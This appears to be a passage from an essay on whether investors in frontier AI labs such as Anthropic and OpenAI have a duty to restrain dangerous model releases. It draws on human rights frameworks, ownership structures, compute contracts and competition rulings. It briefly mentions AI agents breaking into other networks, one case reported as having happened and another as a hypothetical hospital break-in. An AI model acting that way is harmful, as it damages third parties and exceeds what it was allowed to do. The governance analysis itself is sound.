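The concept of a sphere of influence survived in ISO 26000, a voluntary guide to social responsibility. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, began writing the guide in 2005. The working group eventually had 450 representatives of business, labour, governments and other interests, from 99 countries and 42 international organisations. According to Wood, no major international human rights organisation took part directly.

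A near-final 2009 draft stated in several places that leverage can create responsibility and that more leverage generally means more responsibility. Ruggie wrote to the working group in November to object that this would confuse companies, and its leaders rewrote the main passages in consultation with his team. Under the version published in 2010, the ability to influence others does not always bring a responsibility to use it. Whether it does depends on how far the relationship contributes to the harm.

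The revision was incomplete. "Sphere of influence" still appears 34 times, and a passage on labour practices retains the idea that great influence is likely to bring great responsibility to use it. Other passages urge organisations to promote good practice among those they deal with. An investor that wanted to do nothing could therefore cite the general clause, and a campaigner could cite the labour passage in reply.

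### Wood's case for leverage

Wood distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. A company can be responsible for its own impact or for using its leverage over others, and in either case for avoiding harm or for doing good. For an investor in a frontier lab, the four might look like this:

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Refusing to pay for reckless training | Paying for research on defences against cyberattacks |
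| Leverage | Getting the lab to fix a dangerous model | Getting the lab to give poor countries cheap access for medical research |

Wood reads Ruggie's framework as including a responsibility to avoid harm through one's own impact, leaving a little room for using leverage to reduce harm, and rejecting any obligation to do good. Wood defends responsibilities both to avoid harm and to do good, whether they arise from a company's impact or its leverage. An investor's duty to restrain an AI lab would be a leverage-based duty to avoid harm.

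His argument starts from rescue, where, as in Singer's pond, ability alone can create a duty. Much as under the Kew Gardens principle, however, this duty is narrow. The danger must be urgent, the cost small, and, according to some writers, the rescuer must be the only person who can help and almost certain to succeed. Wood thinks that these limits are fair for total strangers. A company that already has a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer is not a stranger, so he relaxes the limits and proposes four conditions:

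- Connection: the company has a morally significant connection to the people at risk or to whoever is endangering them. A close relationship can be enough, and so can a close link between the threatened interest and the company's products.
- Ability: the company can make an appreciable contribution to improving the situation, alone or with others.
- Cost: it can do so at an acceptable cost to itself.
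- Threat: the danger to someone's human rights is substantial.

A stronger connection, more leverage or a worse threat increases the company's responsibility, while a greater burden on the company reduces it. The company need only make a reasonable effort, since it seldom controls the outcome. In Wood's example, a Norwegian oil company in Nigeria need not protest when a court in a part of the country where it does no business sentences a woman to death by stoning, if the case has nothing to do with the company or its industry.

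Under Wood's leverage-based duty, we can expect more of a company with close ties to those involved in an abuse than of a stranger. This duty can never force a company out of business, but he thinks the duty not to cause harm can, if closing down is the only way for the company to stop contributing to an abuse.

A strategic backer's duty depends on whether its funding counts as contributing to the harm. Wood designed leverage-based responsibility for companies that have contributed nothing to the harm, but Amazon helped pay for Anthropic's models. If paying counts as contributing, the cost of stopping does not excuse further payments by Amazon.

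### A strategic backer and a passive funder under Wood's conditions

Suppose again that Anthropic is about to release a model that could run large cyberattacks. Under human rights standards, Amazon and the bus driver whose pension fund owns some Anthropic shares have very different responsibilities.

| Condition | Amazon | Bus driver |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Strong: it owns stock, rents out chips and resells the model | Slight: a fund holds the shares for her |
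| Ability | Perhaps considerable, alone or with Google | None alone, and little through her union |
| Cost | Lost fees and a strained partnership | An evening spent writing letters |
| Threat | Serious | Equally serious |

Amazon has a strong responsibility if it has any real leverage, which is again the factual premise. The driver has a weak one at most. Wood argues that people who cannot act alone may still have to try to act together. He cites a case in which customers in a bar watched a rape. Even if none of them could have stopped it alone, each should have tried to get the others to help. But those customers could easily have overpowered the attacker together, while Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could not outvote its founders on general matters even if they all voted together.

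Wood's conditions also give plausible answers about outsiders. A hospital group about to become the lab's biggest customer has a connection to it, so the group should ask for a delay even though it owns no stock. A rich stranger who could buy voting shares has no connection to the lab, so he may normally leave it alone, whereas the expected-value rule awkwardly implies that he ought to buy the shares.

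The worst dangers complicate this result, because Wood accepts that everyone has a duty of rescue when lives are in immediate danger, whatever their connections. If one phone call from the stranger would certainly stop a massacre, he must make it. For an AI catastrophe, an investor's connection would then matter only when the danger was too distant or uncertain, or the burden of acting too great, for the ordinary duty of rescue to apply. Most decisions an investor would face are probably of this kind, because nobody can be sure that a particular model will cause a disaster or that a particular request will prevent one.

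Ability is therefore necessary for the duty on Wood's account, but usually not enough. He calls leverage a source of responsibility "provided other factors are present", but he also writes that responsibility depends mostly on connections. The premise that whoever has the capacity has the duty is too simple for him. He would still agree with what it implies for investors, since Amazon has the connection and perhaps the ability, whereas the driver has very little of either.

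Critics could complain that words like "appreciable" and "modest" let companies excuse themselves. Wood replies that businesses already apply vague standards in financial disclosure and negligence law. But in those areas, courts and regulators decide hard cases and gradually make the standards clearer. Nobody does this for leverage, so an executive can decide that his company's influence is not appreciable and may never have to defend the decision.

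### Guiding Principles 13 and 19

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Ruggie wrote and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are more limited. They are not a treaty and create no legal liability themselves, but they apply to every business, whatever its size, sector or ownership.

Principle 13 has two parts. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, which include failures to act. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm that has a direct link to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, even if it has not contributed. Principle 19 and its official commentary explain what the company should then do:

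| The company's part in the harm | A hypothetical AI case | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A lab's own agents break into a hospital | Stop or prevent the harm |
| It contributes | A backer presses the lab to skip its safety tests | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible |
| It has only a direct link | A fund owns shares in the lab | Use any leverage it has, try to get more if it has too little, and consider leaving if it cannot |

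Under the commentary, a company has leverage if it can change the "wrongful practices" of whoever is causing the harm. If the company is only directly linked to the harm, the right response also depends on how severe the abuse is, how important the relationship is to the company, and whether ending the relationship would do further damage to human rights.

Ruggie thus used leverage to decide how a company should respond to a harm, but not whether it has a responsibility. Wood argues that this still amounts to a modest leverage-based responsibility, because a company that has not contributed to a harm can do little about it except influence others. Their positions are closer than they look, since Ruggie's "direct link" plays much the same role as Wood's "connection". Wood objects, however, that Ruggie never defines the term and that "direct link" may exclude abuses two or three suppliers away.

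According to Wood, a company that cannot make a difference has no duty, but under Principle 19, a company without leverage should try to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or joining with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. While it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying, and it should accept the damage to its reputation or finances. An investment fund could not escape these duties by buying non-voting shares. Under the commentary, a fund that refused votes would have the same duties as one that never had the chance to get them, though the first seems more at fault.

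Leaving is less useful for reducing the danger from AI. If a fund sells its Anthropic shares, the buyer may care less about that danger. If Amazon stopped renting out its chips, Anthropic might slow down, or it might move to a supplier that didn't scrutinize its work. Under the commentary, a company should weigh the harm that leaving could do.

A strategic backer does not clearly fit one row of the table. The text does not settle whether funding a project counts as contributing to all the harm it does. A backer that kept supplying chips after learning about a specific, serious fault would look like a contributor, while one that bought shares years earlier, with no reason to expect the fault, might only be directly linked to the harm. A backer's duty would then depend on what it knew as well as on how much power it had.

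The table does not include the nurse with one share, because the Guiding Principles apply to businesses. The driver is not covered either, but the firm that runs her index fund is. For passive funders, the standards assign responsibility to the professionals who manage the money.

### Minority shareholders and the POSCO complaint

Investors disputed whether these standards applied to them when they owned only a small stake in a company. A test case involved the South Korean steelmaker POSCO, which planned to build a plant in the Indian state of Odisha that could make 12 million tons a year. Campaigners claimed that the plant would displace more than 20,000 people. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, owned 0.9% of POSCO through the arm that manages the country's oil fund.

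In October 2012, four campaign groups complained about POSCO and two of its investors, Norges Bank and the Dutch pension fund ABP with its manager APG, under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each government that supports the Guidelines runs a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints and offers mediation, and the groups filed with the Norwegian, Dutch and South Korean offices. Since 2011, the Guidelines have included a chapter on human rights that follows Ruggie's framework.

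The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2013) records that the investment arm considered minority shareholders exempt from the OECD Guidelines. The arm turned down mediation and declined to answer any of 32 written questions, partly on grounds of confidentiality. During the case, the UN human rights office advised in a letter that the UN Guiding Principles are not limited to majority shareholders. The Contact Point agreed. It concluded that the arm had breached the Guidelines by refusing to cooperate and by having no strategy, except on child labour, for dealing with human rights risks in the companies it invested in.

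The office expected the arm to concentrate on the countries and industries where abuse is most likely and most severe, not to investigate all 7,000 companies in its portfolio. Before investing, the arm could set conditions or refuse. Afterwards, it could talk to managers, propose resolutions, threaten to sell or work with other investors. A firm that runs an index fund could apply the same approach to frontier AI labs, since a lab whose own chief executive fears a catastrophe would surely need a closer look.

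In its *Complaint regarding POSCO*, Norges Bank Investment Management argued that the Norwegian office should have waited for its South Korean counterpart to consider the complaint against POSCO itself. The objection is reasonable because the Norwegian office had not investigated what was happening in India, but the office was assessing how an investor responds to serious allegations, and an investor cannot know whether allegations are true without looking into them. The South Korean office settled nothing about the plant either, since OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, records that the complaint ended in June 2013 with a finding that the dispute was for the Indian authorities to resolve.

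The case shows that a holding of under 1% can bring responsibilities. It provides little evidence about the role of power, because the office never asked whether Norges Bank could have changed POSCO's plans. The bank's failings were procedural, such as having no policy and not answering questions, and any investor can correct those without influence over anyone. This fits the view that an investor's connection to a company creates the responsibility, and that power affects what more the investor should do.

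The principle has held up better than its enforcement. According to *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors* (Brooksbank, 2015), Ruggie said in 2015 that its application to minority investors was "established, at the level of principle", though financiers were still discussing it. In 2021 OECD Watch publicised a letter in which the UN human rights office confirmed that banks also have responsibilities for shares they hold on behalf of clients. Banks had often replied that the client was the real owner. The same excuse from a fund manager about savers like the driver would now carry less weight.

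Complaints have had less success. The Norwegian office decided not to proceed with two later ones against the oil fund, one about labour rights at the packaging company Crown Holdings and the other about the fund's stake in the South Korean company Daewoo International. It did uphold its recommendations on how the fund should apply the Guidelines. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Norway Refuses to Assess NBIM's Financial Link to Forced Labor* (2015) criticised the Daewoo decision, which came after six months, and urged the fund to drop Daewoo and its parent company, POSCO, over forced labour in Uzbekistan.

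### Technology and catastrophic risk

Since 2019 the UN human rights office has run the B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. In 2023 it published a taxonomy of the risks of generative AI, sorted by the rights they threaten, such as privacy, work and freedom from physical harm. The same year, the OECD revised its Guidelines to cover the harm that can come from developing, selling or, most relevant to investors, financing technology. Neither text sets out what an investor should do about a small chance of a vast disaster.

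The Guiding Principles seem to cover an AI catastrophe. They apply to potential as well as actual harm, and to every internationally recognised human right, including the right to life. Under them, a company should judge a harm's severity by its scale, its scope and whether it can be put right. An AI catastrophe that killed millions would be extremely severe on all three measures.

Applying the principles would still be difficult. They call for consulting the people who might be harmed, but a catastrophe puts everybody at risk, and a lab cannot consult everybody. The principles also don't explain how to weigh a severe but unlikely harm against a milder, certain one. Suppose an investor has only one team to investigate both a lab with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people and a clothing company that underpays 10,000 workers every week. The lab is the greater danger if the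 estimate is sound, but the underpayment is easier to prove because campaigners can produce the payslips.

A more fundamental problem is that the standards concern a company's involvement in harm, which an investor can end without making anyone safer. An investor complies if it tries to influence the lab, fails, and sells its shares after careful thought. The danger may be as great as before, or greater if a rival builds the same model. The standards also define leverage in terms of "wrongful practices". Breaking into other companies' computers is clearly wrongful, but a lab that legally develops a more powerful model in a race with others may deny that it is doing anything wrong. The standards are therefore a better guide to stopping specific reckless acts than to slowing the race between labs.

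### The proper role of business

Ruggie also doubted that companies should take on such large tasks. In his main 2008 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he called companies "specialized economic organs" whose responsibilities should not simply copy those of states. In 2010 he gave the example of a large, profitable company in a small, poor country. If its duties depended on its capacity, people might expect it to run more and more public services, although nobody had elected it. The government would then have less reason to build its own services, and the company might neglect its business or even fail.

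Wood answers that his connection condition prevents this. A company's duty to use leverage would cover only people it already deals with and matters related to its products, and would not apply where using that leverage threatened the company's survival. Its duties would also not reduce the government's. He adds that using influence to take over the work of elected governments would be irresponsible on any view of responsibility.

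His reply works less well for frontier AI. Amazon and Google already deal with Anthropic, and its models are closely related to their products, so the connection condition would not stop them from supervising it. If a few cloud companies had leverage over every leading lab, a duty to use it could make them private regulators of a market in which some of them compete.

The objection is weaker when the demand is narrow. A cloud company that refuses to resell a model until the lab fixes a known fault is acting much like a shop that refuses to stock a faulty heater, and neither is usurping the government's role. How fast the whole industry should develop AI is a public question, and a backer would need a much better claim to decide it. The backer could instead support legislation or common standards, which would leave the decision to governments.

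The backer's managers also have duties to its own shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers who spend a company's money on social causes are spending other people's money without their consent. Wood assumes that companies owe society more than profits, so his argument will not persuade anyone who agrees with Friedman.

The law gives managers more freedom than Friedman suggested. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, courts generally do not overrule a decision that directors made in good faith, with proper information and no conflict of interest. Amazon's directors could justify restraint by saying that a dangerous model would hurt its customers, its reputation and the internet it depends on. Their legal position would be weaker if they said they had made the decision even though it was bad for shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge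 rejected a defensive measure by the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, partly because they had justified it by the site's public-service culture rather than by any benefit to shareholders.

For a very large company, the loss may also be small relative to its value. If a delay cost a $2 trillion company $200 million in fees, someone with $1,000 in its shares would lose ten cents. People who hold the shares through index funds would, like the bus driver, lose more from a serious cyberattack. Small or single-purpose investors are less able to absorb such losses, and a venture fund would need to have told its own investors beforehand that it might sacrifice returns.

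Norges Bank, which manages Norway's state fund, had a mandate to seek the highest possible return. The same mandate linked good long-term returns to sustainable development and required the bank to follow the OECD Guidelines as an active owner, so its duty to make money did not generally excuse ignoring human rights.

A venture partner on a lab's board owes his duties as a director to the lab and its shareholders as a whole, so he cannot simply vote as his fund wishes. This is another limit on the fund's leverage, but it could also help restrain the lab, because he may have to oppose a reckless release that the fund would profit from.

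Managers can avoid much of the conflict by acting early. The commentary on the Guiding Principles notes that companies can reduce risks while drafting a contract. If a backer makes outside testing a condition of its investment, its shareholders receive shares on those terms, and its managers need not justify a sudden sacrifice later. A backer that invests without such a condition must later rely on whatever votes, vetoes and business ties its agreements with the lab already contain.

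## Ownership and contract records on who can restrain a lab

Anthropic's listing made many of these agreements public, at least in outline. OpenAI is still private and has disclosed less. At Anthropic, the formal power belongs to seven founders and a trust with no financial interest in the company. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, so any influence they have over Anthropic comes mainly from supplying its computing power and selling its models.

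### Stakes without votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A, which carries one vote per share. Amazon and Google own Class N, which has the same financial rights but no vote unless the law requires one. By Lichtenberg's count, Amazon holds 1.94 billion shares (14.6% of the company) and Google holds 1.77 billion (13.4%). At the offer price of $83, the two holdings were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

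Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and it still holds some of them. Exchanging them all would give it 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, but it can exchange notes only while its stake is no more than 12%. Amazon already has 14.6%, so the cap and that figure probably rest on different share counts. At $83 a share, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, against roughly 13 billion in issue. The larger number presumably includes shares that noteholders and employees can still claim, and Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be about 11% of it.

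The cap binds Amazon only loosely, because Amazon can waive it. For now, Amazon "has elected not to waive" it, according to an amended filing quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) described Google's stake in June as "hard-capped" at 15%. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the limit in the latest deal is 14.99%, and Google can waive it too.

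More shares would probably not bring more votes. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reported that the notes Amazon exchanged at the listing became non-voting stock. The preferred shares Amazon held before then had no votes either. It is unclear whether Amazon or Google ever had the chance to buy voting stock, which matters in judging whether either is to blame for having none.

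Delaware law normally gives Class N holders a separate vote on changes to the company's charter that would damage the rights of their class. Amazon owns 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, by Asianet Newsable's figures, so together they could block such a change. This right protects the terms of their shares, but it would not help them stop a dangerous model.

Investors can sometimes put pressure on a company by threatening to sell, but Amazon cannot do this credibly yet. According to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*, Amazon's agreement with the banks that ran the offering barred it from selling for 27 days, then frees only 1.8% of its holding, and can restrict the rest for up to a year. When Amazon does sell, its Class N shares will generally become Class A shares in the hands of an unrelated buyer, who would then have votes that Amazon never had.

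### Founders, trustees and directors

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which has no claim on Anthropic's profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A company called Founder LLC holds the share for them. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four founders can therefore settle any general shareholder vote without owning large stakes. Amodei's stake is about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

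The founders hold more than 50.1% of the vote, because they also own ordinary voting shares. The holdings Financial Express lists for them total about 1.7 billion Class A shares. If Amazon's shares are a third of Class N, there are some 7.6 billion Class A shares, and the founders' portion would add around 11 percentage points to their vote. This is a rough estimate, since the 1.7 billion includes options and some shares that Amodei votes on other people's behalf. But it suggests that all other holders of voting stock together have about 40% of the votes.

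Anthropic's board has seven directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and removes four of them. The founders choose the other three through the general shareholder vote. Venture firms have sometimes obtained a board seat as a condition of investing. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, joined Anthropic's board in 2023, when Spark led a funding round. Since the listing, no outside investor has been able to win a seat by votes alone.

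The trust looks like the strongest formal check on a reckless release, but it works indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself and would have to choose directors willing to do so. It may also be hard to bring a question about a particular model to those directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such a decision to go to the board. He also noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

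Mowshowitz is more sceptical. He reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, since employees have their own class of stock, which votes on certain limited matters. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the founders face little formal resistance as long as their staff agree with them, and an investor who wants a model delayed has to persuade the founders.

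Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law also lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the early December price of $110.76, that is about 18,000 shares, which a group of small investors could put together. Neither Amazon nor the small investors would need votes to sue.

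Most such suits would probably fail, because courts defer to informed, disinterested directors here too. A suit would also take months, while a release might be days away. Still, the threat of a suit gives directors a reason to record why they thought a model was safe, and passive funders can threaten to sue about as effectively as strategic backers can.

### Computing contracts

Anthropic has promised very large sums to its suppliers, several of which are also its investors or rivals. Lichtenberg reports the figures for Google and Amazon from the final prospectus, and Hindustan Times reports the others from the October filing.

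| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Investor, reseller and rival |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Investor, reseller and rival |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Investor, reseller and rival |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Investor |
| SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models | Up to $120.5 billion | Rival |

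These numbers do not measure the suppliers' power, because a promise to buy binds the buyer. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon their minimums "regardless of actual usage". Similarly, a tenant with a ten-year lease owes the rent even if he moves out, but that obligation does not by itself let the landlord evict him. To restrain the lab, a supplier needs something else, such as a clause that lets it suspend the service, or the freedom to refuse more capacity when the lab asks for it.

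The minimum payments may even make restraint harder. Anthropic owes an average of about $16.5 billion a year to Google and $11 billion to Amazon, even while a training run is on hold. It could use the idle machines to serve customers, so it would not waste all of this money, but a long pause would still be expensive. The suppliers receive their minimum income whether or not Anthropic trains a new model, so Amazon would lose less rent from a delay than one might expect.

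Hindustan Times' account of the filing sets out what Anthropic owes and how hard it would be to leave, but it describes no clause that would let a supplier cut Anthropic off. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer whose use of the service endangers Amazon's systems or other people's. Large customers usually negotiate their own terms, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's contract includes a similar clause. If it does, Amazon could act when AI agents on its machines were breaking into someone else's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It would be much harder to argue that the clause covers a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

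Without such a clause, cutting off a customer that has paid would be a breach of contract. Amazon might accept the damages to prevent a catastrophe, but its other customers would wonder whether they could rely on it. Refusing to sell a customer new capacity is easier. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs or those of other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". Suppliers may already be doing some of this. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports, based on a leaked copy of the filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

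The suppliers can apparently slow Anthropic down, if only by serving it last, but this has two limits as a safety measure. Capacity takes years to plan, so a refusal today would affect the models of 2028 but not a release this week. Anthropic has also spread its orders so widely that neither Google nor Amazon accounts for much more than a fifth of the commitments in the table. Anthropic says moving work between suppliers would be "costly, time-consuming", but a company that already uses several can shift some of its work more easily than one that depends on a single provider.

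Google has a stronger position than its contract alone gives it, because it designs the chips on which much of Anthropic's work runs. Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on these chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another chip design.

The Taiwanese company TSMC may have more physical power than any of them. It makes chips for Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Anthropic says that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. TSMC holds only a tiny stake in Anthropic, as part of the $26 billion private placement. If it made fewer AI chips, every lab would slow down, so the replacement effect would be small. But it could hardly use this power against one reckless lab, and it would know little about which lab was reckless.

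### Marketplaces and what they reveal

Many customers buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023. They made up 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and 48% in the first half of 2026. Lichtenberg gives 44% for the first nine months of 2026. If both 2026 figures use the same definition, the share must have fallen to about 40% in the third quarter, so Anthropic may be becoming less dependent on these sellers.

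A cloud company that refused to sell a new model would hurt Anthropic, though by less than these percentages suggest. Suppose Amazon's marketplace brings in 20% of Anthropic's revenue. If customers moved half of that spending to other sellers of the new model, Anthropic would lose at most 10% of its revenue. It would lose less if Amazon refused only the new model and kept selling older Claude models, because some customers would keep using those. The refusal would also embarrass Anthropic publicly, but it would not keep the model off the market.

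Amazon would also give up fees. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales through them in 2025. They may keep more now. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion and its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion, though part of those fees went to other partners.

Customers without any stake may have comparable influence. RTTNews reports that two of them accounted for roughly a fifth of Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year. Either could probably get a meeting with Amodei, and neither would face an investor's share lock-up or conflicts of interest. Under Singer's principle, they would have much the same duty as Amazon. Wood would also count them as connected to the lab, like the hospital group negotiating its contract.

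Reselling also gives the cloud companies information. Anthropic told investors that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and may learn things about its operations that help them compete. This information is mostly commercial, and a company that sees Anthropic's prices does not necessarily see its safety test results. Nothing in these descriptions indicates that Amazon would get early warning that a model can run cyberattacks. Knowledge is one of the conditions of the Kew Gardens principle, so the case for Amazon's special responsibility is weaker if it learns of the danger no sooner than the public does.

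The listing gave ordinary shareholders some information. Hindustan Times reported that the October filing disclosed a month-long pause in training and security failures involving four models. Mowshowitz thinks, however, that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, since it mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly. An investor who relied on the filing alone would have a less complete picture than an outside inspector with access to the lab.

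### Future money and the cost of restraint

An investor who has promised more money can threaten to withhold it. By October, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and had committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google had invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, of which around $10 billion remained after it bought shares in the private placement. Together, the two had up to about $25 billion in commitments they had not yet invested.

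The remaining promised investment might have mattered a great deal before Anthropic's listing. Anthropic now has the $131 billion it held in October and the $107.3 billion it raised in November, so the promised money would add only about a tenth to its funds. It will need far more than it has to meet its computing bills, but it can also sell shares to the public or borrow. Google's remaining investment depends on performance targets, and if these are for sales or computing use, as they seem to be, they would encourage Anthropic to grow faster instead of restraining it.

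Lenders could have more control, because loan agreements often require the borrower to get the lender's consent before certain decisions. The Next Web reported in the summer that Anthropic was arranging a credit line of more than $10 billion with its banks. Amazon is also a lender through its unconverted notes, but it is unclear whether they give it any right to approve Anthropic's decisions. Consent clauses usually protect repayment, so they tend to cover new debts and asset sales, and a bank would not normally ask for a say over software releases.

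Amazon's stake also gives it a financial reason not to use whatever influence it has. Counting all its notes as shares, Protos valued Amazon's holding at $386 billion in early December, or 13.6% of Amazon's own market value. If a delay at Anthropic cut its share price by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $39 billion on paper, far more than a few months of fees. The loss might be temporary, and Amazon could not have sold most of the shares anyway. But its executives report these gains to their own shareholders, and Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic accounted for most of the $62.9 billion in private-investment gains that Amazon recorded between January and September.

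The growth of Amazon's stake has therefore given it a larger interest in Anthropic's long-term survival, which a catastrophe would end, but also more to lose from any caution that investors dislike. Google would lose money in the same way, but less of it, and would recover some if customers moved from Claude to Gemini.

### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it and owns 26%. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation appoints and removes every director of the business. The memorandum gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. No equally explicit arrangement at Anthropic has become public.

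The Foundation is an unusual investor, but it has the clearest control rights of any investor in a frontier lab. If capacity creates duties, the Foundation's should rank ahead of Microsoft's or Amazon's. It could not be accused of meddling for using its power, as Amazon might be, because it has that power in order to supervise OpenAI.

The committee might still hesitate to intervene. The chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to step in against Altman's judgment. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, whom the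 Foundation appointed in September 2026, attends the business's board without a vote. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports a $1.25 trillion valuation for a funding round in November. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, so the Foundation has even more to lose on paper from a delay than Google has at Anthropic.

Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth $135 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. The stake is probably smaller now, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026 and left the company worth $852 billion. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its 27% would have shrunk to about 23%. The same calculation would apply to the Foundation's 26%, unless that figure already allows for the new shares.

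Microsoft's rights have shrunk too. Until April 2026 it had exclusive access to OpenAI's models, and the arrangement was to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people. WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reports that a new agreement ended the exclusivity and removed that clause. Financial Express' *Microsoft stock in focus as OpenAI deal gets reworked* sets out the terms:

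- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies may have one too.
- OpenAI's products appear first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.
- OpenAI may sell all its products through any other cloud.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.

Under the old terms, if Microsoft had refused to carry a model, OpenAI would have had few other large cloud sellers. Now OpenAI could offer the same model through Amazon. The Azure clause gives Microsoft the first chance to sell a product but does not seem to let Microsoft block it.

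OpenAI told prospective investors in a document that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion" of its financing and computing power, and that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. An OpenAI spokesperson called this standard legal language that had been in place for years, which is fair, since companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning shows that losing Microsoft would hurt OpenAI, but not on what grounds Microsoft may leave. Those terms may not come out before 2027, because OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. OpenAI has also turned to CoreWeave, Google and Oracle for more computing capacity.

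Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter ending in September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Altman knows that a Microsoft executive who threatened to end the partnership would be threatening a large part of the company's own business.

OpenAI also needs outside money more than Anthropic does. According to SmartAsset, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of its new round by early November and could raise up to $20 billion. Earlier reports had put its goal at $30 billion or more. An investor about to put in several billion dollars could ask for a safety condition and expect OpenAI to consider it.

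### What competition authorities decided

Regulators have examined some of these relationships, including contracts that the public cannot see, because an investor with influence over a company may weaken competition. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one firm *material influence* over another's policy, which is a lower threshold than control. A minority shareholder may have this influence through votes, a board seat or a commercial relationship on which the other firm depends.

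In September 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small to meet the tests in British merger law, so it cleared the deal without deciding how much influence Amazon had. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, after an inquiry that began within weeks of Altman's return to OpenAI, it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. None of the three partnerships went on to a full merger investigation.

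These decisions support the idea that strategic backers differ greatly in power, even when their deals look alike from outside. But Google now has a far larger stake in Anthropic and a contract worth at least $121.3 billion, while Microsoft has lost its exclusive rights at OpenAI. The CMA might rank the two differently today. It was also assessing influence over commercial policy, such as whom a lab sells to and on what terms. Someone who can influence a lab's prices cannot necessarily get it to fix a dangerous model, although the date of a release is partly a commercial decision.

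Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on the same three partnerships in January 2025. They found that the agreements gave the cloud companies shares of the labs' revenue and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, and required the labs to spend much of the money they received on the investors' cloud services. They worried that the arrangements could make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers and could give the investors sensitive technical and business information.

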